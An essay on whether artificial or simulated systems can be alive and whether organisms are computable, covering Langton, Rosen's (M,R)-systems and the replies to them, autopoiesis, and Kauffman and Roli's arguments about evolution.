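In 1987 Langton organised a workshop at Los Alamos that gave the field of artificial life its name. In the opening essay of its proceedings, *Artificial Life* (1989), he argued that life depends on how matter is organised, not on what it is made of. On this view, if artificial parts played the same roles as the molecules in a cell, the result would be alive in the same sense as the cell, even if the parts existed only in a computer. Philosophers call this strong artificial life, to distinguish it from the weaker view that computer models are useful for studying life.

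A bacterium constantly replaces its molecules, and after enough divisions its descendants contain almost none of the original atoms, but the way the molecules are arranged and interact persists. If the particular atoms do not matter, there is good reason to take seriously the idea that the kind of atom does not matter either.

Langton's favourite example was a program by Craig Reynolds that moves bird-like figures called boids around a screen. Each boid keeps a minimum distance from the others, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and heads for the middle of the group. The boids wheel about and split around obstacles like starlings, though the program has no rule for the flock as a whole. Langton accepted that boids are not birds, but he thought their flocking was real flocking, because a flock is a pattern of movement and the program produces that pattern.

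### Digestion and arithmetic

Searle objected to this kind of reasoning, as applied to minds, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He wrote that nobody could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, however accurate the program.

But simulating some processes is the same as carrying them out. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and the user enters 7 + 5, the simulated display shows 12. The user has the sum, so it would be odd to say that the laptop only simulated adding. The point of adding is to get an answer, which is the same in any medium, whereas digestion has to turn food into substances that a body can absorb.

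Whether a simulated bacterium could be alive therefore depends on whether living is more like adding or more like digesting. Langton assumes it is like adding, but a critic who simply replies that it is like digesting is also making an assumption, so both need a further reason.

A defender of Langton can reply to critics that a simulated cell does eat within its own world, since simulated enzymes break down simulated sugar and the cell grows as a result. But the simulated sugar is a set of numbers, which represent sugar only because the modellers read them that way. Alfred Lotka first devised a pair of equations to describe chemical reactions, and ecologists now use them for predators and prey. A computer solving those equations contains neither a world of chemicals nor a world of foxes until someone decides which the numbers represent.

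Programs that do not simulate anything are stronger evidence for Langton's view. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. His system, Tierra, soon contained parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. We can see that these programs reproduce and evolve without treating them as stand-ins for organisms, because a copy of a program is a real copy and a program that runs out of memory space leaves no descendants. Ray thought of this as making life rather than modelling it.

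Computer programs can therefore do at least some of what living things do, but they do not metabolize. Margaret Boden argued in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) that an organism uses energy to build and maintain its own body, and that nothing in a purely virtual world does this. Ray compared processor time to energy, but his programs do not use it to build or repair the chips they run on. If metabolism is essential to life, as most biologists believe, Tierra's programs are not alive, even though they evolve.

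This conclusion doesn't require life to be made of any special material. In a podcast summarised in Web Directions' *Evolution “Doesn’t Need” Mutation*, Agüera y Arcas uses an artificial kidney to explain why function distinguishes living matter from other matter. The example supports his critics equally well, because a dialysis machine cleans the blood without any kidney tissue, whereas a program that simulates a kidney cleans no blood. Langton was right that organisation can survive a change of material, but many of the body's functions still need some material to carry them out.

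Real chemistry isn't enough for life by itself either. In July 2026 a laboratory at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, assembled from non-living ingredients. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that it eats, grows and divides, but needs a great deal of outside help and breaks down after about five generations, perhaps because of its ribosomes. Saey (2026), in *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, concludes that it is not alive. SpudCell takes in real food but lacks the organisation to keep itself going. The simulated JCVI-syn3A has much more of that organisation, but it takes in no real food.

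The genetic code resembles arithmetic, because a program that looks up each codon of a messenger RNA gives the actual order of amino acids, which a chemist could use to make the protein. Scientists at the Venter Institute could edit the genome of their minimal bacteria as a computer file and build the DNA from it. But they still had to put that DNA into a living cell, because the file could not supply the ribosomes and membrane.

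## Rosen's case that organisms cannot be computed

A bacterium inherits ribosomes and a membrane, which a genome file lacks, from earlier bacteria and keeps making more of them. Robert Rosen (1934–1998) thought organisms differ from machines because they make their own parts in this way. In *Life Itself* (1991) he tried to prove that this also makes organisms impossible for any Turing machine to compute. His teacher, Nicolas Rashevsky, had wanted biologists to set aside the matter in organisms and study only how they are organised. Rosen's argument accordingly contains very little chemistry and is about a diagram with four letters.

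### Four letters in a circle

Rosen borrowed two kinds of cause from Aristotle. The material cause of a loaf is the flour, and its efficient cause is the baker. If b = f(a), then a is the material cause of b, and f is the efficient cause. For a falling stone, f is a law of motion, and physics does little to explain why that law holds. In a cell, f includes the enzymes, and their origin can be explained, since the cell made them.

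Rosen called his scheme the metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system, and published a first version in 1958. It has three equations:

f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) suggest roughly what the letters might stand for in a cell.

| Letter | Role | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raw material | Food and energy from outside |
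| f | Metabolism: turns A into B | Enzymes, and the membrane that stops chemicals drifting away |
| B | Product of metabolism, which also makes Φ | The whole network of reactions |
| Φ | Repair: makes f | Perhaps DNA and RNA |

Enzymes wear out, so something (Φ) has to replace them. But Φ wears out too and needs a maker, which needs its own maker, and so on without end. Rosen's circle ends this series by having B, which the cell already produces, make Φ. "Repair" is a slightly misleading name, since Φ makes new enzymes instead of mending old ones, and some later authors prefer "replacement".

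Each of f, Φ and B drives one process and is the product of another. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, meaning that the organism makes everything that drives its processes. It still needs food from outside, because closure applies only to efficient causes. Rosen held that a material system is an organism exactly when it has this closure. A laptop doesn't have it, because a factory made its processor.

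The third equation is the hardest to match with real chemistry. Read literally, it means that the cell makes Φ out of its enzymes. Mossio and colleagues find this implausible if Φ is DNA and RNA, since cells need enzymes to make those molecules but don't use the enzymes as raw material.

### Models and simulations

Rosen accepted that computers can imitate living things, but he distinguished simulating from modelling. For him, the parts of a model must depend on one another in the same way as the parts of the real thing, while a simulation only has to give the right results. He argued that a computer simulation turns the efficient causes of the original into material causes, or data for the computer to work on. In a simulation of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, for example, an enzyme is a set of numbers that the processor operates on. Rosen concluded that nobody can learn from a simulation how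 the causes in the original system depend on one another.

*In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) replies that people run simulations largely to learn about causes, as when engineers study the flow of air over a wing. Wells's own example is a simulation that follows a bullet into a sheet of glass, microsecond by microsecond. How much people learn from it depends on whether the programmer represented the right features of the bullet and the glass. Wells is right about this, but the simulated enzymes still don't drive the computer that simulates them.

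### The proof

Rosen counted a process as simulable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input and then halts. A mechanism, in his terms, is a system whose models are all simulable. He assumed that an organism is a mechanism and looked for a contradiction:

1. Suppose a Turing machine can run every model of the organism.
2. Then there is a largest model, which contains everything anyone can know about the organism, and it is the sum of a finite number of smallest models. On paper, the organism comes apart into separate pieces and nothing is lost.
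3. In a system like that, each job belongs to a particular piece. A component that does two jobs must consist of two pieces.
4. In the version of the circle that Rosen used for the proof, f does two jobs, because it makes B from A and also makes Φ from B. So f splits into f₁, which makes B, and f₂, which makes Φ.
5. Φ now has to make both f₁ and f₂, so it splits as well. That leaves f₂ with two things to make, so it must split again, and so on without end.
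6. A finite number of pieces can't allow for endless splitting, so the circle never closes. But organisms are closed, so they are not mechanisms.

If Rosen's proof works, every organism has at least one model that no Turing machine can run. Computers could still simulate many things about an organism.

### Rosen against von Neumann

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine looks like a counterexample because it builds its own constructor, copier and controller, but Rosen argued in 1959 that the idea of such a machine contains a paradox. If we treat the machine as a function from raw materials to products, a machine that makes itself is one of its own products. But we have to list a function's possible products before we can define it, and that list can't be complete until the machine is defined. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, report that the logician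 Lars Löfgren accepted the proof but thought self-reproduction could still be consistent if someone specified it from outside the machine.

Von Neumann's grid seems to avoid the paradox. The 29 states available to each cell determine all the possible patterns before anyone designs a machine, and the parent and its offspring are two separate patterns. Programs have since run the whole cycle of reproduction.

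In *Life Itself*, Rosen objected instead that von Neumann equivocated between hardware and software. Wells answers that von Neumann kept them apart, since the loose parts in his reservoir are hardware and the description is software. This is true of the reservoir version. Rosen's objection is stronger against the grid version, where the constructor and its tape are both data for the computer that runs the grid. If someone built the reservoir version, each machine would depend on an earlier machine of the same kind for its working components. This comes close to Rosen's own standard for life, yet each machine would be following a coded program.

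### Chu and Ho against Louie

Wells found a simple mistake in step 2's argument that there is a largest model. Rosen reasoned that without one, models could be refined forever, so there would be infinitely many programs, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. He thought this was clearly impossible, but the whole numbers written in decimal are infinitely many finite strings of ten digits. This is a serious gap because the proof depends on there being a largest model.

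In 2006 Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, disputed step 3, the claim that each job in a machine belongs to a particular piece. Suppose a grid like the Game of Life has a working machine in its left half and nothing in its right. If Rosen is right, some square on the left does part of the machine's work. If the machine is in the right half instead and the left half is blank, that square has the same possible states but does none of the work. So whether a piece does a job depends on what surrounds it, and can't be determined from a list of the pieces and their possible states.

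Chu and Ho conclude that either step 3 is false of machines, or Rosen's diagrams don't describe machines at all. Either way, the proof fails to separate organisms from machines. They also complain that Rosen never explained how to derive his diagrams from a full description of a system's states, so it is unclear what his arrows mean.

A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, declared this argument "null and void". He said that Chu and Ho had offered a counterexample to a proven theorem, defined mechanisms wrongly and copied one of Rosen's diagrams incorrectly. Chu and Ho replied to each charge in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). They said that a correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and that in any case they had only examined Rosen's own simplest example of a machine. Louie had objected that their definition made a one-way implication run both ways,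 but they answered that their argument needed only the direction he accepted. They also said that their diagram matched Rosen's and that their argument did not depend on its details.

Chu and Ho make the stronger case in this exchange. But Louie pointed out that Rosen had called life non-computable without saying that artificial life was impossible. Chu and Ho answered that by artificial life they had meant life inside a computer. Rosen's argument therefore doesn't rule out making a living cell from chemicals, as the builders of SpudCell hope to do.

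In a more mathematical paper, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) tried to prove that no finite system with more than three states can be divided into parts in the way Rosen's proof requires. For example, two lamps that can each be on or off have four joint states, and a reading from each lamp is enough to identify the state. But Chu and Ho's definition requires sorting the four states into two groups so that the first lamp never changes within one group and the second never changes within the other, which is impossible.

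This result is less damaging to Rosen than it looks. Two lamps are obviously separate parts, so a defender of Rosen could fairly reject the definition. It pools the states of both parts in a single list, and Chu and Ho had themselves noted in 2006 that such a list describes a system with one part or the other present, but never both. In any case, they conclude only that Rosen hasn't proved the theorem, which may still be true.

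### Solving the equations

Even if Rosen's proof is flawed, his conclusion could be true, so it matters whether a computer can satisfy his equations. Mossio and colleagues solved them in Church's lambda calculus.

In this notation, λx.x+1 is the function that adds one to its input. The input goes on the right, so (λx.x+1)5 = 6. To work this out, one drops the "λx." and puts 5 in place of x. The input can also be a function, and a function can even take itself as input, which is written xx. This suits Rosen's circle, where B is a product in one equation and a maker in another. His equations become:

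fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Replacing B with fA in the last equation gives Φ = (fA)f. Putting both results into the middle equation gives:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

This defines f in terms of itself. To find an f that fits, Mossio and colleagues turn the right-hand side into a function:

G = λx.((xA)x)(xA)

Now the requirement is just f = Gf. In other words, f must be a fixed point of G, an input that G returns unchanged. (The fixed points of squaring are 0 and 1.) The λ-calculus has a standard expression that produces a fixed point for any function:

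Y = λy.(λx.y(xx))(λx.y(xx))

To see that it works for G, write W for λx.G(xx). Then YG is WW. Applying W to W means putting W in place of x in G(xx), which gives G(WW). So:

YG = WW = G(WW) = G(YG)

G leaves YG unchanged, so f = YG is a solution. The other two letters follow:

B = (YG)A

Φ = ((YG)A)(YG)

As a check, ΦB is ((fA)f)(fA), which is Gf, which is f.

Programmers routinely use definitions that refer to themselves, a method called recursion. For example, the factorial of a number n, written n!, is n × (n−1)!, and 0! is 1. To find 3!, a computer works out 3 × 2!, then 3 × 2 × 1!, then 3 × 2 × 1 × 0!, which is 6. The Y combinator lets the λ-calculus handle such definitions.

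Rosen's circle has no base case, like 0! = 1 for the factorial, to end the process. To work out YG, a computer first has to work out YG, so it runs forever without producing anything. Mossio and colleagues accept that their solution doesn't halt and say that it needn't be biologically interesting. They offer it only as proof that computable solutions exist, and expect that more complicated ones could look more like metabolism.

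They also solve the version of the circle that Rosen used in his proof, where f makes both B and Φ. This only means that f gives B for input A and Φ for input B, just as the squaring function gives 4 for 2 and 9 for 3 without needing a separate part for each.

In later work, Rosen argued that organisms cannot be computed because they are impredicative. An impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Rosen claimed that no algorithm can build anything impredicative. Mossio and colleagues reply that his equations are only circular, because the letters refer to one another and not to a collection that contains them. In any case, computers can handle impredicative definitions. Jean-Yves Girard's System F, a logical system that depends on them, has helped computer scientists design programming languages. Anthony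 Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used impredicativity to argue that living systems are not computable, wrote in 2008 that there was no necessary connection between impredicativity and non-computability.

### Must a computation stop?

Cárdenas and colleagues rejected the λ-calculus solution in 2010. Gatherer and Galpin report two of their objections in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (2013). One is that B plays two roles that Rosen kept separate. As a product, B is everything metabolism makes, but only some of those products help to make anything else. This is a fair point about cells, and addressing it would require more detailed equations, but it is no reason to think those equations would lack a computable solution.

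The other objection is that Rosen required a computation to halt. Gatherer and Galpin answer that the standard definition of a computable function allows inputs on which the machine never halts. They add that if Rosen was using a different definition, his conclusion means much less.

Rubin and colleagues argued in 2026 that if every computation must halt, checking whether an arbitrary system achieves closure amounts to solving the halting problem, so Rosen was right. But the halting problem shows only that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It is easy to prove that some programs, such as the six-rule adder, halt.

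Running forever doesn't make a process uncomputable either. One of the machines in Turing's 1936 paper cycles through the same four states forever, printing 0 and 1 alternately, and Turing counted such a sequence as computable. Wells thinks this machine refutes Rosen outright because its states form a closed loop. That goes too far, because each state only leads to the next and doesn't produce it, and nothing in the machine produces the rule table or the head.

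Rosen's equations also have a solution that halts, made of three programs that ignore their inputs. The program f prints the complete text of B and stops, B prints the text of Φ and stops, and Φ prints the text of f and stops. Then f(A) = B, B(f) = Φ and Φ(B) = f, as Rosen required. Programmers write rings of programs like this. The ring is nothing like a cell, but it shows that the equations alone don't make a system impossible for a Turing machine to compute, even if every computation has to halt. As the next step, Mossio and colleagues propose a version in which three programs write one another while doing something that resembles metabolism, repair and replication.

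### A circle of molecules

Gatherer and Galpin tried to simulate the circle as a set of chemical reactions. Each letter stands for a single kind of molecule. The enzyme f turns A into B, and the enzyme Φ turns B into f. B is also an enzyme, and it turns f into Φ. They described these reactions in Bio-PEPA, a process algebra that lists, for each kind of molecule, the reactions it takes part in and whether each one uses it up, produces it or is catalysed by it. An enzyme first binds its raw material, and the pair then either separates unchanged or yields the product.

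One run kept A at 1,000 molecules and started with 1,000 of f and none of B or Φ. The system settled at about 286 free molecules of f, 495 of B and 577 of Φ. It was then making about 28 molecules of f per unit of time. Half of these became Φ, and the other half decayed.

The balance depends on settings so precise that a cell that needed them wouldn't live long. The model's equations show that if f decays at a rate of 0.05, the numbers hold steady only if Φ decays at 0.02426, the rate Gatherer and Galpin used. The system runs down if either molecule decays faster, and grows without limit if either decays more slowly. When Gatherer and Galpin raised the rate for f to 0.07 in another run, the steady state disappeared.

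The system can also stop by chance. With a different set of rates, the averaged equations predicted a steady state, but in one simulation with random reactions everything stopped at time 500. Gatherer and Galpin describe this mixture of survival and death as life-like. The resemblance is weak evidence of life, because any reaction that depends on a few molecules can run out of them by chance.

They believed that their model included all the productive steps in Rosen's diagram, but they did not claim to have refuted him. Rosen had said that systems like his have no states, whereas any simulation passes through a series of states, and they left this question open. They had also reduced a whole metabolism to one pathway. They expected Louie to object, since he had dismissed a similar model by Prideaux, built with software for electronic circuits, as merely a simulation. If that objection is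 enough, no program could count against Rosen, because everything a computer runs is a simulation in that sense.

### Systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea in the early 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes keep making the components that carry them out and those components also form the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Rosen's equations don't include such a boundary. The standard example of an autopoietic system is a cell, which keeps rebuilding its own membrane.

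*Towards Autopoietic Computing* (Briscoe and Dini, 2010) reports an argument by Letelier and colleagues that autopoietic systems can't be computed because they are a kind of (M,R)-system. This argument depends on Rosen's proof that (M,R)-systems can't be computed. Gatherer and Galpin note that other authors argue the reverse, that (M,R)-systems must be computable because computers can simulate autopoietic systems.

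Briscoe and Dini add that an autopoietic system can create an unlimited number of new states, while a computation has to be finite. But only the rules of a Turing machine have to be finite. The six-rule adder works on numbers of any length, so it can produce an unlimited number of different tapes.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe published a computer simulation of a simple autopoietic system in 1974, in which a catalyst on a grid makes links that join into a membrane around it. When McMullin and Varela rewrote the program in the 1990s, they found that the original had contained an undocumented rule about when links could bond. Letelier and colleagues took this as a sign that autopoiesis can't be computed. But the computer had followed the undocumented rule like any other, so the discovery shows only that the published description was incomplete. Rubin and colleagues make a better criticism. They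 point out that the simulated system did not make its own catalyst, so it was never closed by Rosen's standard.

### The hardware underneath

Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen on one important point, that nobody has built a Turing machine that makes its own reading head by running. Three programs that write one another form a closed circle, but they all run on the same processor, and none of them can replace it if it burns out, whereas a bacterium routinely replaces its ribosomes.

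Cells make their own hardware and present-day computers do not, but this difference does not affect what the hardware can compute. If a robot factory began making all its own processors, it would have the same closure as a cell, and the processors would compute the same functions as before. Even if Rosen was right that every organism has this closure, an organism could still be a computer.

Rubin and colleagues consider the published refutations of Rosen inconclusive and say that they aren't trying to settle the matter. They distinguish three things that "non-computable" can mean in this dispute:

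- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can describe the system completely.
- An account of the system as a machine that processes symbols leaves something important unexplained, even if its predictions are correct.

They place Rosen's strongest claims under the first two meanings, and Maturana and Varela's mainly under the third. The fact that a cell makes its own hardware supports only claims under the third.

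To support a claim of the first kind, Rubin and colleagues point to protein folding, one of Rosen's favourite examples. A cell needs folded enzymes to stay organised, and they say enzymes can't fold properly outside an organised cell. They argue that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, only makes statistical approximations from shapes scientists had already measured. But one program's need for data doesn't show that every algorithm would need it.

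Mossio and colleagues also allow that a full model of life might not be computable. If so, they would look for the reason in the turbulent, continuous chemistry inside a cell, where a tiny difference can grow until a step-by-step simulation no longer matches what the cell does.

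## The case that life follows no fixed list of rules

Some biologists argue, independently of Rosen's proof, that organisms are not Turing machines. A Turing machine's symbols, states and rules must be fixed before it starts. Nobody fixed these for life, and organisms have come to depend on things that made no difference to their ancestors. These biologists doubt that any list drawn up beforehand could have included those things.

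### Picking out what matters

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to individual organisms, using a distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules settle what counts as a piece, a move and a win, so a chess program never has to work out what else might matter. Organisms live in a large world, where they could respond to endlessly many features and clear signals are rare. An organism has to single something out before it can follow a rule about it. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and they think even bacteria do it.

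What matters depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. A porpoise and a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, both swim in water. The paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly feels this stickiness, but it needs a streamlined body.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism couldn't select everything relevant to it by formal procedure alone, because this would lead to an infinite regress. A procedure that searches for relevant features needs limits on where to look and a test for success. Finding those takes another search, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because the organism has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right one. A general definition of relevance wouldn't end the search either, because the things that matter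 in different situations have no property in common. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, but deny that any program can capture all of it.

This is a good argument against the idea that organisms reason their way to everything they do. But the regress ends when some part of the organism responds to one feature and ignores the rest without choosing to. Jaeger and colleagues' own example, a bacterium swimming towards food, works like this. They describe its behaviour as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, shaped by trial and error over countless generations. A program can also have built-in responses, and it can acquire them by mutation and selection. In Ray's Tierra, parasites came to depend on their neighbours' copying code, although Ray had written no rule about parasites.

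Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, discuss an even simpler case, a toy model called Bittorio that Varela and others used. Bittorio is a ring of cells in a cellular automaton. It switches between stable patterns when it meets certain sequences in its surroundings, and ignores others. Its own structure determines which sequences affect it, yet it is a very simple program.

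Jaeger and colleagues would answer that nothing is good or bad for Bittorio. They say a program gets its goals from its programmer, while an organism gets them from having to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. This difference is important, but two machines with goals from different sources could still compute the same functions.

Jaeger and colleagues' argument that the physical Church–Turing thesis is false relies on Rosen's claim that no computer can fully capture closure to efficient causation, so it has the same gaps as his proof. They separately claim that organisms can't be completely formalised and that this limits how well we can explain them, however much we can predict about them. This second claim is mainly about explanation, like the one Rubin and colleagues find in Maturana and Varela.

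### From lung to swim bladder

In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli make a similar argument about evolution. They begin with a billiard table. Before anyone plays a shot, the table's edges fix the range of positions and momenta the balls can have. Physicists call this range the phase space, and they use the laws of motion to work out the balls' path through it. Kauffman and Roli say that evolution has no fixed phase space, because organisms keep finding new uses for old parts.

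One of their main examples is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish stay at one depth without sinking or rising. Palaeontologists think it evolved from a lung. A lung's function is to take in oxygen. The air inside also makes the fish more buoyant, but at first this was only a side effect, like the sound a heart makes. In Kauffman and Roli's account in *A third transition in science?* (2023), water got into some fish's lungs and left a sac containing both air and water. The proportion of air now affected whether the fish floated or sank. Natural selection could favour fish whose sacs kept them at one depth, and over many generations the side effect became the sac's function.

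Suppose a fish has a mass of 1,000 grams and its body, without any gas, takes up 950 cubic centimetres. In fresh water it displaces only 950 grams of water, so it sinks. If its swim bladder holds 50 cubic centimetres of gas, the fish displaces 1,000 grams and hovers. A biologist studying the lung would measure how much oxygen reaches the blood, but for the swim bladder they have to measure the volume of gas, because evolution has made a different quantity important. Similarly, there was no blood pressure to study before hearts evolved.

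Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and some proteins in the lens of the eye began as enzymes. Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody could have deduced the new functions from the old ones. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman had already concluded in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that no physical law entails the course of evolution, because nobody can write equations for quantities they can't yet name.

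A zoologist who had seen only fish with lungs could have worked out that the air in them affects buoyancy. The zoologist would have found it much harder to foresee that this effect, out of all the lung's side effects, would one day become the organ's function.

### Uses that nobody can list

To show that no list of such uses is complete, Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. Someone can drive a screw with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut, or tie it to a stick to spear fish and then rent out the spear for a share of the catch. They call the number of uses indefinite, since it is no particular number, such as 17, and there is no obvious way to show that it is infinite. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what people will use one for a thousand years from now. One use also doesn't imply another. Knowing that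 an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't let anyone deduce that its corners will crack coconuts.

Under an axiom of set theory, two sets are identical if they have the same members. *The World Is Not a Theorem* argues that this axiom fails for the uses of objects, because nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. Since mathematicians can build numbers and equations from sets, Kauffman and Roli draw the drastic conclusion that none of this mathematics applies to the appearance of new functions in evolution.

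This doesn't follow. The axiom states what makes two sets identical, and doesn't require anyone to be able to prove that they are. For example, consider the set of inputs on which a program halts. No procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether their sets are the same, but they are still sets. The uses of a screwdriver and an engine block are also plainly different, because people don't use an engine block to drive screws.

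A better objection is that "use" is too vague to define a set. Wedging a door and wedging a window could count as one use or two. But the vagueness of the word needn't affect what can be done with a screwdriver. Kauffman and Roli describe their argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", yet they still conclude that organisms acting in the world can't be universal Turing machines.

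### Unpredictable, unlistable and uncomputable

That conclusion depends on running together three claims:

- Nobody can predict what new functions evolution will produce.
- No finite description covers every future use of a thing.
- No Turing machine could carry out or simulate the process that produces new functions.

Kauffman and Roli make a strong case that people can't predict new functions. They point out that this differs from forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather. A weather forecaster knows which quantities to predict and can estimate the likely error, but someone forecasting evolution doesn't know which quantities will matter. They also consider the objection that a vast intellect, of the kind the mathematician Laplace imagined, could calculate everything from the positions of all the particles, and reply that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". If so,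 their argument is about what people can know, and doesn't rule out prediction by a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory.

The screwdriver is also decent evidence that nobody can complete a list of uses. But a process can follow a short set of rules and still produce more results than anyone could list, as the six-rule adder does.

Showing that evolution is uncomputable requires a different kind of evidence. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish ordinary unpredictability, where we don't know enough, from cases where no algorithm could determine a system's future even in principle. The future might depend on the answer to an undecidable question, such as whether a certain program halts, on the exact value of a number that no algorithm can produce, or on events so random that no description of them is shorter than the full record. Nothing in the swim bladder example involves an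 undecidable question or an infinitely exact number. Some mutations may be truly random, but a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate them, even if it couldn't predict which ones would happen.

### Simple rules, surprising results

The Game of Life shows that a process can be unpredictable and still be computable. Each square on its grid has eight neighbours. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other square is dead at the next step. For example, in a row of three live squares, each end square has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle square has two, so it survives. The squares just above and below the middle have three each, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and at the next step a row again.

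The same rules also produce gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, and people have used gliders to build a universal computer. Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) explain in *Biological arrow of time* that, as a result, no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever reach a chosen final pattern. They quote Charles Bennett's remark that such behaviour, "though determined", is unpredictable even to someone who knows the starting condition completely.

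Yet a laptop can easily work out what a small pattern will look like after a thousand steps. The undecidable question concerns an unlimited future. So even if someone proved that evolution raises undecidable questions, evolution could still be computable step by step.

The rules of the Game of Life don't mention gliders. People watching the grid invented the word to describe what they saw, and the program ran as before. New biological functions could likewise require new descriptions without changing the underlying rules. Archimedes' principle, which relates buoyancy to the water a body displaces, applied to fish with lungs long before any fish had a swim bladder. Biologists would have needed a new variable to describe fish once swim bladders evolved, but the same principle still determined the buoyant force on them.

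Kauffman and Roli's figures for proteins also help to separate physical possibilities from biological uses. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>260</sup>, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. They calculate that even if each of the universe's 10<sup>80</sup> particles made a new one every 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds, making them all would take 10<sup>37</sup> times the age of the universe, although their starting numbers actually give about 10<sup>120</sup> times. Either way, the list of possible proteins is finite, and a very short program could print it given enough time, whereas the list of things that proteins might be good for is open-ended.

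If the laws of physics are computable, a Turing machine could in principle follow every atom in a lake as swim bladders evolved there, without any rule about buoyancy or breathing. Kauffman and Roli reply that such a description starts at the wrong level. Selection acts on the whole fish, so the reason the swim bladder exists involves the fish's survival, not just its atoms. They are right about the explanation, because someone who read a complete record of the atoms' movements might never learn why fish have swim bladders.

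But the record would still include everything the atoms did when some fish died and others left offspring. To show that no computer could produce the record, Kauffman and Roli would have to show that atoms in living things break the known laws of physics, or that those laws are uncomputable. Jaeger and colleagues, who make much the same argument about novelty, say their account is entirely compatible with known physics.

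### Evolution as an escape from its own codes

Prokopenko and colleagues use the theory of uncomputable problems to explain why life seems to grow more complex. They take up a puzzle from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld and the biologist Carl Woese. If the rules of evolution evolve, there must be further rules for changing them. Those rules evolve too, so there seems to be an infinite hierarchy of rules.

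Foraging ants leave scent on the ground and head for places where it is stronger. A short path to the food emerges, though no ant carries a description of it. Unlike the scent trail, genes carry a compressed description of some features of the body. The body reads this description, and natural selection acting on bodies gradually revises it. Prokopenko and colleagues call this self-modelling.

They conjecture that every such code eventually becomes too limited for what organisms could do in their surroundings. Evolution relieves this tension by producing a new way of encoding information, which opens up new possibilities and, in time, creates new tensions. The genetic code and human language are examples of such encodings. Because each new encoding adds to what came before, evolution has a direction, which they call the biological arrow of time.

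They compare the limits of a code with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose someone has numbered a list of sets of whole numbers, beginning like this:

| Set | Contains 0? | Contains 1? | Contains 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Set 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Set 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives a set that isn't on the list. The new set leaves out 0, contains 1 and leaves out 2. It differs from set 0 on whether 0 is included, from set 1 on whether 1 is included, and so on for every set on the list. So even an infinite list misses some sets, and there are more sets than numbers to label them. Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar mismatch between what an organism can encode and what is possible for it.

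Prokopenko and colleagues take the idea of endless expansion from Turing, who imagined connecting one of his machines to an oracle, a black box that answers a question no ordinary machine can. With an oracle for the halting problem, the machine can determine whether any ordinary program halts, but it can't do the same for all machines that have this oracle. That takes a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have a harder halting problem of their own, so the series never ends. They suggest that major steps in evolution resemble moves from one oracle to a stronger one.

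The comparison is suggestive, but a real move up Turing's ladder would let organisms solve a problem no Turing machine can. The genetic code gave cells a new way to store recipes for proteins, and there is no evidence that it helped them solve the halting problem. Ordinary programs can also change their codes. Turing's universal machine keeps another machine's rules on its tape, so a program can rewrite those rules, and even the rules for rewriting them, while the universal machine's own rules stay the same.

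This also suggests an answer to Goldenfeld and Woese. Rules can change at any number of levels as long as one level underneath them is fixed, and in biology that level could be physics. Prokopenko and colleagues set out to treat evolution as a computational process that keeps enlarging the range of problems it works on, so they don't need it to be uncomputable.

### Mechanisms without a rule table

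In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) agree that organisms don't follow a list of rules. A table determines a Turing machine's next step, but an organism's physical structure determines its next step directly. A rule table is our way of recording that one state reliably leads to another.

They think this reliability matters more than the missing table. If a cell's parts responded arbitrarily, the cell would soon fall apart, so life depends on consistent mechanisms, which algorithms describe well. In the 2026 article, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands add that if organisms do have an uncomputable component, its influence must be very small, or it would destroy the order that keeps them alive.

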